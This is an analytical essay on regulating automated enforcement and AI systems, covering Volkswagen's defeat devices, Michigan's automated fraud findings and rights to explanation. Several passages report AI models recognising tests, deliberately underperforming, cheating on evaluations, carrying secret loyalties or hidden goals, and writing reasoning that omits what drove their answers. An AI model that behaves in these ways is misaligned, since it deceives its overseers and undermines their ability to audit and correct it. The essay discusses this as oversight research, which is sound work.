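Using software also removes witnesses. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports that in Orange City, Florida, a colleague sitting nearby noticed an officer looking up his ex-girlfriend. The chief in Creve Coeur allegedly needed other officers to do some of the tracking, and any of them could have refused or reported him. Unlike a search tool, an AI system could be designed to refuse such orders and report them to an outside body, but this protection would work only if the official could not change the system's instructions.

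The problem would be harder if someone had built the disloyalty into the system. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, discusses the danger of secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. Like the fictional Consensus-1, such a system could decide every ordinary case correctly, and it would not need a suspicious instruction that could appear in the log.

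There is some evidence that auditors can find hidden aims. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal other than loyalty to a person, and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth did not. It could only question the model as a customer would and had no access to its training data. A police department that rents its AI system from a company would usually be in the fourth team's position.

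## Volkswagen's emissions tests and regulation by measured performance

A police department that rents an AI system depends on a product that another organisation built and understands better. Regulators of cars, buildings, food and chemicals have long been in this position, and have argued for decades over whether to tell firms what to do or to judge them by results. Volkswagen's diesel cars exposed a weakness in judging by results. For nearly seven years, they passed laboratory emissions tests but exceeded the legal limit on the road.

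### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in.

- Technology-based regulation prescribes the means. American passenger trains, for example, must have a design in which parts of each car absorb some of the force of a crash.
- Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the firm to decide how to achieve it. Under a limit on pollution from a car's tailpipe, the maker can adjust the engine, change the car's weight or fit equipment that cleans the exhaust.
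- Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan for its own risks. Under rules from 1996, American meat and poultry plants must work out what could go wrong at each stage of processing, set a limit at each point where they can control the danger, and record their checks. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

Police forces and tax offices work under all three kinds of regulation. A warrant requirement prescribes the means. Queensland's contract with its traffic-camera company regulates performance by setting accuracy targets. Written impact assessments, which the IRS lacked for two of its AI uses, are a form of management-based regulation. Outcome-based accountability applies performance-based regulation to the enforcers themselves.

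Coglianese and Lazer compare the three by asking how easily the government can measure results, and how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

| Kind of rule | Works best when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the means | Firms are alike and their methods are stable | Firms differ, or their technology changes quickly |
| Set a result | The government can measure the result cheaply and accurately | Nobody can measure the result reliably |
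| Require a plan | Firms differ and results are hard to measure | The government can't make firms plan seriously and follow the plan |

Researchers have hardly tested this theory. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, searched for a systematic study comparing performance rules with other kinds and found none. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still called the reasons for preferring performance rules "largely theoretical and conjectural".

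The measurement problem is worst for rare disasters. A regulator can monitor a chimney's smoke continuously, but meltdowns are too rare for counting them to measure a nuclear plant's safety. Engineers instead predict the plant's performance with models that can't include every possible accident. A participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe warned that such predictions can lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own data too favourably. The workshop's report suggests that prescribing the means rather than the result may be better where the danger is high and a known technology works well. On that reasoning, a legislature might set a maximum error rate for automated parking fines but forbid software to order an arrest without an officer's approval.

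A result also has to be measurable early enough for someone to act on it. An emissions test gives a reading within minutes, but it may take ten winters to show that a wall keeps out water.

### Clean in the laboratory

The United States limits how much pollution a car may emit, and carmakers show that their cars comply by testing them in a laboratory. Every car is tested under the same conditions, so the results are comparable. Volkswagen's software detected the test and kept emissions low during it, then let them rise on the road.

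Volkswagen had something to gain from cleaning exhaust fully only in the laboratory, because a car that did so could be more powerful and cheaper to run. According to AEI, a Washington research institute, one of the two practical ways to remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust uses fuel that does not power the engine, which reduces fuel economy and performance.

Regulators found out about Volkswagen's excess emissions only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* puts emissions on the road at more than 40 times the legal standard. The chief executive resigned, and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

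A fortyfold difference is far too large to blame on traffic or weather, even in a sample of two cars. Cars of the same model also run the same software, so a result from one is strong evidence about the others. Thousands more laboratory tests would not have revealed the difference, because the cars would have passed them all.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had dealt with a similar case before. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force. The EPA claimed that the engines met the standard under those test conditions but switched to a dirtier setting after some time on the open road. Coglianese and Nash estimate the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the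 manufacturers denied cheating but settled for $83 million.

American law already banned devices that defeat emissions tests, so a stricter ban would not have helped. The EPA needed to measure cars under the conditions people drive in. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads, with measuring equipment on board, as well as one in the laboratory. A road test is harder for a car's software to recognise, but a maker that knows the speeds and temperatures the test allows could still design a car to do well only within those limits.

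### Failures without cheating

A firm can meet a performance standard honestly and still do harm. Early American airbags protected many people but killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. The required crash test used dummies the size of an average man, and the airbags opened at a speed that suited a body of that size. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes. An auditor can make the same mistake by testing enforcement software on typical people's files. The software might handle those files correctly but mishandle those of people with two surnames or no fixed address.

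According to The Regulatory Review, a performance-based approach to building rules in New Zealand contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaking and mouldy buildings. This could happen without anyone deceiving an inspector, because a new wall can look sound when it is approved and start to rot years later. An inspector judging whether the wall will stay dry has to rely on a prediction.

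Builders may repeat a mistake many times before the results appear. If they build 5,000 houses a year by a faulty method and leaks appear after eight years, there will be 40,000 faulty houses before anyone sees the first leak. The government can then tighten the standard, but all 40,000 will still need repairs.

The delay in enforcement usually comes from appeals. Suppose an agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a month, 2 per cent of them wrong, and the first appeals take 18 months to decide. The agency will have made 36,000 wrong decisions before it has a ruling to learn from. Reviewing a random sample of decisions in the first week would reveal the problem. Early sampling would not work where the harm takes years to appear, or where it destroys the means of correcting it, as a coup would.

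### When an AI system recognises the test

Airport screeners could sometimes spot their testers, and AI systems increasingly can too. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried a training method intended to stop models from secretly pursuing their own aims. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that the method greatly reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests made the results hard to interpret.

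Later tests found the same ability in models from other companies. In September 2025 Apollo Research reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of being tested and signs of deliberately underperforming. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it usually does. But an auditor who knows that a model can tell tests from real use has less reason to assume that its conduct in one predicts its conduct in the other. This problem is harder for the law than Volkswagen's case, because someone at a car company has to decide to install a device that defeats the test, and a court can punish that decision, whereas a model may learn to distinguish tests during training without anyone intending it.

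Cheating can also make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

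| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

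METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because a company that catches clumsy cheating would probably also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Apollo Research raised the same doubt in July 2026. It noted that visible misbehaviour was declining in the most advanced models, but found that the training methods companies use in practice made models more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward.

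An AI system that can recognise a test is a problem for anyone who judges enforcement software by results. When a police force records fewer wrongful searches each year, it has normally either improved or changed its records. A better score for such an AI system could also mean that it has become better at being tested. METR thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

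### Copies, updates and new conditions

Software also differs from a staff of officials in ways unrelated to deception. One is that every copy has the same faults. Suppose each of 1,000 officers has a 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a particular kind of document, independently of the others. About ten will misunderstand it, and the chance of more than 25 doing so is negligible. If 1,000 copies of one program with the same 1 per cent chance replace the officers, the average is still ten. But there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy misunderstands the document and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

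Second opinions lose value for the same reason. If two officers each independently miss one error in ten, they will both miss only one in a hundred. A second copy of the same program will tend to miss the same errors as the first. A person whom one officer misjudges may also do better with the next, but not if every office uses the same software.

Shared faults do make auditing easier. An auditor who tests one copy learns about all of them, as with the two Volkswagens, and one repair can correct every copy. This advantage lasts only while the copies stay the same and receive the same information.

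An update can change the software's behaviour between audits. Officers change too, as they retire or go on courses, but seldom all at once. Suppose an agency audits its software every January, and a February update gets an extra 1 per cent of decisions wrong. The January audit is no evidence about the updated version, and at 100,000 decisions a month, the agency will make about 11,000 additional mistakes before the next audit.

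*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a memorandum that addressed this problem. In it, the Biden administration told federal agencies to test their AI in real-world conditions at least once a year, and again after significant changes to the software or the conditions of use. President Trump has since rescinded the executive order behind the memorandum.

An auditor can retest an updated system by running 100,000 old files through both the old and new versions and comparing the answers. If 500 differ, reviewers can read those 500 files and decide which version was right. This can find new faults without much review, but it will miss any error that both versions make.

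Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. One night in 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, and the person supposed to supervise it was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night, though nobody can know whether the extra tests would have prevented the death.

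Enforcement software might perform differently when the season changes. A camera that identifies seatbelts reliably in summer may do worse during winter in a cold part of Australia, when drivers wear thick coats over dark belts. If an audit of 3,000 summer photographs finds no errors, that is strong evidence that the error rate is low for similar photographs. It is much weaker evidence about winter photographs, and hardly any evidence about how the cameras would perform if the government suddenly used them to enforce a curfew in an emergency.

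### Requiring firms to manage the risks

Coglianese and Crum conclude that the best general approach to AI is to regulate management. AI products differ too much, and change too quickly, for a government to prescribe their design. Uniform performance tests also work poorly because the possible harms from a general-purpose model are too numerous to list and often hard to define. They make an exception for narrow tasks. An AI braking system can take the same test as any other brake, and by that logic a seatbelt camera can meet an accuracy standard. A system that reads case files, questions witnesses and recommends charges would be much harder to test this way.

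Under their proposal, a company would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, respond to the problems and repeat the process. Regulators could require attempts to make the system misbehave, a channel for reporting harm, and access to the company's records and training data. The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk uses, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

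Some evidence suggests that planning rules can work. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower toxic air pollution in states with laws requiring firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food plants had to adopt safety plans. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, but this was self-reported, and one project was enough to count.

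The obvious objection is that such rules rely on trusting the firm that needs regulating. Coglianese and Lazer model two decisions to show when that trust is reasonable. A firm will plan without being forced if it expects to gain more from the results than the planning costs. It will then carry out the plan if doing so turns out to be profitable.

| | Carrying out the plan is profitable | Carrying out the plan loses money |
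|---|---|---|
| Firm expects planning to pay for itself | No rule needed | Require the firm to carry out the plan |
| Firm expects planning to lose money | Require planning | Require both |

They think the last case, where the government has to require both, is probably the most common. Suppose a supplier of enforcement software could check for errors affecting people with unusual names. The check costs $100,000, and the supplier expects it to bring in only $60,000 of extra business, so it won't check unless it has to. If it did, it would find a fault that costs the public $2 million in wrong fines and would cost $500,000 to repair. The repair would save the public more than it costs, but the supplier would lose money by making it.

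A rule that only required suppliers to repair the faults they found would discourage them from looking and reward those who hid what they found. As with nuclear inspections, a rule that also required them to check for faults would need a penalty heavy enough to deter suppliers who expect to escape detection.

Management rules therefore depend on outside inspection. Coglianese and Crum warn that without it firms may simply "go through the motions". The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say that regulators usually combine management rules with specific ones, and need the ability to audit and inspect. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out that people sometimes mislabel management rules as performance-based. The difference matters to a police force buying software, because a certificate that the supplier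 manages its risks is not evidence of a low error rate.

Outside inspection of AI companies still depends heavily on their cooperation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. By contrast, the researcher who tested the Volkswagens on the road didn't need the company's permission, because anyone can buy or borrow a car.

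Management rules are even weaker when the organisation that writes the plan is also the likely source of the abuse. A police chief who wanted to misuse a system would be unlikely to list himself as a risk, so a legislature would have to require the plan to include misuse by senior officials.

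## Michigan's automated fraud findings and the claim to a reason

Volkswagen's regulators at least tested its cars, though in the wrong conditions. Michigan's unemployment agency issued automated fraud findings for nearly two years and reviewed them only after it had ended the practice. It also told the people it accused very little about what they were supposed to have done. Checking the results or giving people proper reasons might have exposed the problem early, though each would have exposed a different part of it.

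### How the software found fraud

According to Government Technology, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and was used on cases dating back as far as 2007. In a lawsuit over the system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked. The software searched benefit records for discrepancies, flagged a case and sent the person a questionnaire. It then applied a logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules, to issue a finding. It also collected money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

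According to the claimants' complaint, summarised in a 2019 appeals court opinion available from the Caselaw Access Project, the software sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer had any reason to check. If someone answered yes to any question, or did not reply within ten days, the software concluded that the person had knowingly lied. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) adds that the software did not tell people why it suspected them.

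For many of the findings, the agency took the pay an employer had reported for a three-month quarter and averaged it over every week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. The average is $500 for each of the thirteen weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 a week for eight weeks. Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with people's annual incomes.

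In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been eligible for every payment and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

### What the reviews found

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the software flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state first re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the larger final review.

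| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review (2017), computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review (2017), computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The well-known 93 per cent figure did not come from a random sample. If all the cases in the first review were also among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 74 per cent of the rest. Across both groups in the final review, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent. A further 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals.

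In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone, so they could still owe money after the reversal. The error was in the penalty, as with Queensland's wrongful licence suspensions, and an audit that checked only whether the state had overpaid someone would have missed it.

### What a small audit would have shown

A small audit could have revealed this. If 85 per cent of findings were wrong, an auditor who checked ten at random would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least five errors. The software flagged an average of about 2,400 cases a month. At that pace, if the agency had checked ten findings in the first month and stopped the software at the end of the second, it would have accused people in about 4,900 cases instead of 53,633.

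That assumes the auditor would have recognised the errors. The agency normally averaged wages until the US Department of Labor disallowed this. An agency auditor who followed the same practice would have approved the woman's fraud finding.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the findings that staff had also handled and had reversed 47.5 per cent. The agency attributed 72 per cent of those reversals to averaged wages. An auditor who accepted averaging would therefore have found errors in about 13 per cent of cases instead of 47.5, which is still a bad result but one that an agency under time pressure might have tolerated.

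The results of appeals were another warning sign. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found judges had upheld fraud in only 8 per cent of appeals. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, but that alone is unlikely to explain so low a figure. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It had begun growing before MiDAS started, so the software was not its only cause.

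### What a reason would have added

If the agency had written to the woman, "You reported no earnings for the week of 10 March, but our records show $500," she could have sent her dismissal letter. The agency would also have learned from a few hundred such replies that its averages were false, even if its auditors believed them. Fifteen per cent of the reversals the agency analysed in May 2017 came after staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. No one could have found those errors by reviewing the existing files.

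The state's auditor separately criticised the notices. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it accused them. Years after the software was last used, a claimant was still arguing in a case before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) that her fraud notices had contained too little information.

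An explanation helps people only if they receive it. Even if Michigan had sent a careful explanation to an abandoned online account, the case would still have ended in a fraud finding after ten days.

Giving people reasons also does not correct errors in their favor, because they rarely contest a payment they should not have received. After March 2020, Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion on claims that it should have flagged as potentially fraudulent, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). Only a measure of results that included unflagged claims could have shown how much the agency was missing.

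### The courts and the settlement

The court orders were mainly about procedure. In January 2017 federal judge Robert Cleland told the state to stop collecting money unless staff had individually reviewed and confirmed each finding, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In February the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency signed an agreement that committed it to the reforms it had made since ending computer-only findings, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

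Bauserman and others sued in state court for damages. They argued that the agency had taken their property without meaningful notice or a chance to be heard, which violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court voted four to three to let their claim proceed. The majority held that people can seek money from the state for such violations if no other adequate remedy exists. It did not decide whether the agency had broken the law.

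The state settled for $20 million, and a court approved the deal in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The approval came more than eight years after the software stopped issuing findings on its own. The class had about 3,000 members, for an average of roughly $6,700 each before any deductions.

### The case for trusting results

Michigan's failure does not show that software should never decide such claims. Coglianese has doubts about uniform performance tests for general-purpose AI, but he sees a large role for software that decides individual cases, which he calls algorithmic adjudication. American agencies have to justify their decisions, and he thinks they could do so by explaining the software's purpose, describing its data, and showing that it performs at least as well as the existing process.

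He compares software to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain how it works. He adds that well-designed software with accountable designers would have no private interests, whereas thousands of officials might shirk or take bribes.

The comparison is a good one, but it also shows what Michigan's claimants lacked. The food company learns the temperature the inspector recorded and can check it with its own thermometer, while the woman whose wages were averaged never learned which number had counted against her.

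To show that software is accurate, an agency needs something to compare it with. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes prospective benchmarking, in which an agency adopting an AI tool reserves a random set of cases for people to decide in the ordinary way and compares their results with the tool's.

Michigan could have done this in four steps.

1. Each month, the agency draws 100 of the 2,400 flagged cases at random, before the software issues any finding.
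2. Examiners decide those cases without seeing the software's conclusion.
3. The software records what it would have decided but takes no action.
4. Somebody compares the two sets of answers.

At four hours a case, two or three people could review the 100 cases within weeks. If the software found fraud in 90 of them and the examiners found it in ten, the agency would know that something was badly wrong. The agency should also sample some unflagged cases to find fraud that the software missed. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt at the Securities and Exchange Commission to compare its software's flags with an investigator's independent view, particularly for filings that the software had not flagged.

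Benchmarking can also detect a decline in the tool's performance when claimants or the economy change, because it continues after the tool is in use. An agency that rents its software can benchmark it without seeing the code. Benchmarking keeps some officials in practice at deciding cases by hand, and without that practice nobody will know how to judge whether the software is right.

### When people are the standard

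Prospective benchmarking measures disagreement, and disagreement is the same as error only if the people are right. Suppose a case has only two possible answers, the software gives the wrong one in a share *s* of cases, and examiners do so in a share *h*. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in

*s* × (1 − *h*) + *h* × (1 − *s*)

of cases. The table applies this to three situations and adds one in which the examiners and the software make exactly the same mistakes.

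| Software wrong | Examiners wrong | Do they make the same mistakes? | Cases in which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | – | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | No | 23% |
| 23% | 0% | – | 23% |
| 85% | 85% | Yes | 0% |

Software that is wrong in one case in 20 can disagree with careless examiners as often as software that is wrong in almost one case in four disagrees with perfect ones. Michigan's investigators would have been a poor standard for judging the software, because the agency later reversed 44 per cent of the findings they had handled. It reversed 85 per cent of the findings the computer made alone, but the investigators' cases may have been harder, so the gap between the two rates is not a fair measure of how much the investigators helped.

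An agency can deal with careless examiners by sending every disagreement to a team for a full review. Engstrom and Ho suggest using teams for the benchmark cases themselves. Mistakes that the examiners and the software share are harder to catch, because they produce no disagreement to review. If Michigan's examiners had averaged wages as the software did, the benchmark results would have looked excellent. An outside expert who asked how the agency calculated weekly earnings would have been more useful than adding another thousand cases to the benchmark.

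After years of using software that flags certain errors, the examiners who check it may stop looking for others. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. This is a reason to hide the software's answer from the examiners and to include some who learned the job before the software arrived.

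Engstrom and Ho admit that examiners may have a stake in the result. Those who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard on the benchmark cases, and those who like the tool might make the decisions they expect it to make. Agencies also have little incentive to find out that an expensive system has failed. Sunnyvale, California, which President Clinton praised in the 1990s for managing by measured results, changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell, and later abandoned it. Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the President could require benchmarking, or that courts could treat decisions made with untested software as arbitrary.

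Benchmarking would have caught Michigan's averaging, which affected thousands of people, provided the examiners knew not to average. Because it checks only a sample, it would almost certainly miss a single decision made out of spite.

### Four jobs that reasons do

Even with a perfect benchmark, the woman whose wages were averaged would not have learned why the state was taking her tax refund. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of giving reasons. Reasons can correct an error, guide someone's conduct, show respect for the person, and limit the official's power.

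A low error rate does not help anyone correct the errors that remain. If only 1 per cent of Michigan's 53,633 fraud findings had been wrong, about 536 people would still have had a wrong finding to challenge, assuming one finding each. The agency's statistics could not have identified these findings, and the people accused could not have found the mistakes without knowing what the agency believed about them. For a similar reason, courts seldom overturn one person's penalty on statistics alone.

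The legal scholar Danielle Citron made the classic argument for this use of reasons in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She warned that automated systems often deny people proper notice, and that programmers can unintentionally change a law when they turn it into code. Her remedies included an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each decision, so that a person can find the step that went wrong, which in Michigan would have been one line of arithmetic.

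An error rate cannot guide conduct. Someone who learns that 99 per cent of penalties were correct still does not know what to do differently next month. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right to an explanation on informed self-advocacy, the ability to pursue your interests within an institution and hold it to account. Both require some knowledge of the institution's rules. Her argument is damning for Michigan, where the woman would have had to report wages she had not earned to avoid a fraud finding.

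A published rule can often guide conduct better than a letter sent after the event. However, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that some agencies, such as the IRS, have to keep parts of their rules secret. Such an agency can still tell a person which conduct it is penalising without revealing how it detected it.

People who favour judging enforcement by results are least persuaded by the argument that giving reasons shows respect. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, argued from the 1980s onwards that fair procedure matters for human dignity as well as for accuracy. An official who acts against you without giving a reason treats you as an object to manage, not as a person who can understand and answer. American law partly reflects this view. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that pupils suspended without a hearing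 could win damages even if they deserved the suspension, but no more than one dollar.

Agencies seldom have to choose between giving a reason and getting the decision right, because writing down the facts behind a fraud finding takes little effort and usually makes it more accurate. Given that choice, most people would probably prefer a correct decision without a reason to a wrong one with a reason, and an agency that rarely accuses the innocent shows them a kind of respect. A form letter with a stock phrase shows little respect for the person who receives it. Coglianese accepts part of Mashaw's point. He worries that a heavily automated government would lack empathy, and wants people to keep some chance to speak to a person who acknowledges their situation.

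### Limiting power without giving reasons

An official who has to justify each action finds it harder to act out of spite, whereas a low error rate can hide a few vindictive cases. Kroll and colleagues describe someone selected for an audit who worries that a bureaucrat singled them out instead of applying a rule. Even publishing the rule would not settle this, because the person could not tell whether anyone had followed it.

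Their solution replaces the reason with a mathematical proof. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which keeps the rule secret and prevents the agency from later swapping in a different one. For each decision, the agency then issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to this person's file, gave this result. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals neither the rule nor the file. If an official imposed a penalty that the rule did not produce, there would be no valid proof for it.

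Kroll and colleagues call the guaranteed property procedural regularity, meaning that one set of rules, fixed in advance, applied to every case. They say it does not make the rules good. MiDAS might have passed the test, because it seems to have applied the same bad rule to everyone. The proof would also hold if somebody had put false information in the file. The proof could prevent some targeted abuse that no sample would find, but it cannot do the other three jobs.

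A written reason limits an official's power less than it seems to, because the official can invent one. The Milwaukee police officer who typed "investigation" 179 times gave a reason each time, but those reasons would have restrained him only if somebody had checked them against case files.

### A reason that nobody can check

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues on these grounds that explanation is not enough. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows why she lost but cannot tell whether 0.73 was right. To challenge it, she needs to verify the data, compare her treatment with that of similar people, or test what would have changed the result.

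Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025 and recorded whether the people affected had obtained evidence about the system.

| Access to evidence | Cases resolved | Person or regulator succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 109 | 101 (93%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

Among the cases with access, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. The only success without evidence came in 2021, when California's unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts after public and political pressure.

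The numbers are suggestive at best. One researcher classified every case, and only 11 resolved cases fell in the group without access. Stewart also acknowledges that the pattern almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. The study therefore does not show that giving people evidence would make them win. It better supports the narrower point that a person who cannot check a reason can do little with it.

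Stewart proposes a right to counterfactual interrogation. After an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered copies of her file to the same version of the software and see whether the result changed. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to explain why.

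If a Michigan claimant had replaced the quarterly total with her actual weekly wages, the fraud finding would probably have disappeared. Stewart would let people test fraud-detection systems only through licensed representatives, so that cheats could not use the tests to learn how to avoid detection. An organisation could also rig the test version of its software, as Volkswagen did, so Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators.

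### Rights to an explanation in Europe and Canada

European law gives people some right to reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, notes that experts still argue about what this phrase requires. Daly (2023), in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, wrote that the law gave no free-standing right to an explanation of a particular decision, only to general information about the system.

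The EU's Court of Justice has since read the law more generously. In December 2023 it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

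A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the company might comply by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the testing Stewart wants, except that the company chooses which changes to describe. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs her interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

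The ruling is of limited use against the police, because a separate directive, not the GDPR, governs their work on crime. The AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that software did not make alone. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain high-risk systems obtain from the organisation using them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. This right will probably be of little use before the Act's main duties for such systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, because organisations will not yet have to keep the records needed for a good explanation.

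Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, as Daly describes it, accepts a general answer on a web page for decisions with little impact, but requires an individual explanation when a high-impact system refuses someone a benefit. Departments face no sanction for ignoring the directive, and Daly thinks a scheme like Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact, because the government could reverse its decisions.

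Canadian courts have more power. In *Barre v Canada* (2022), officials had cancelled two women's refugee status after comparing their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women suspected that the match came from facial recognition software, which is less reliable for Black women. The judge quashed the decision, mostly because the official had given inadequate reasons for refusing to look into their suspicion. She did not have to find that the match was wrong or know the software's error rate.

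### Whether the stated reason is the real one

All these rights assume that an organisation can say why its software reached a decision. Douglas writes that anyone can follow each step of a simple model, such as a decision tree, from the data to the result, but that engineers can only estimate which features mattered in a model too complex to follow, and the estimate may be wrong.

MiDAS was a set of logic trees, so the agency could easily have given every claimant the exact rule that had flagged them, but it withheld these reasons. Douglas concludes that governments should limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret, although complex models tend to be more accurate.

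Language models make the problem harder to see, because they can write fluent reasons for anything. To test whether such reasons are genuine, researchers at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

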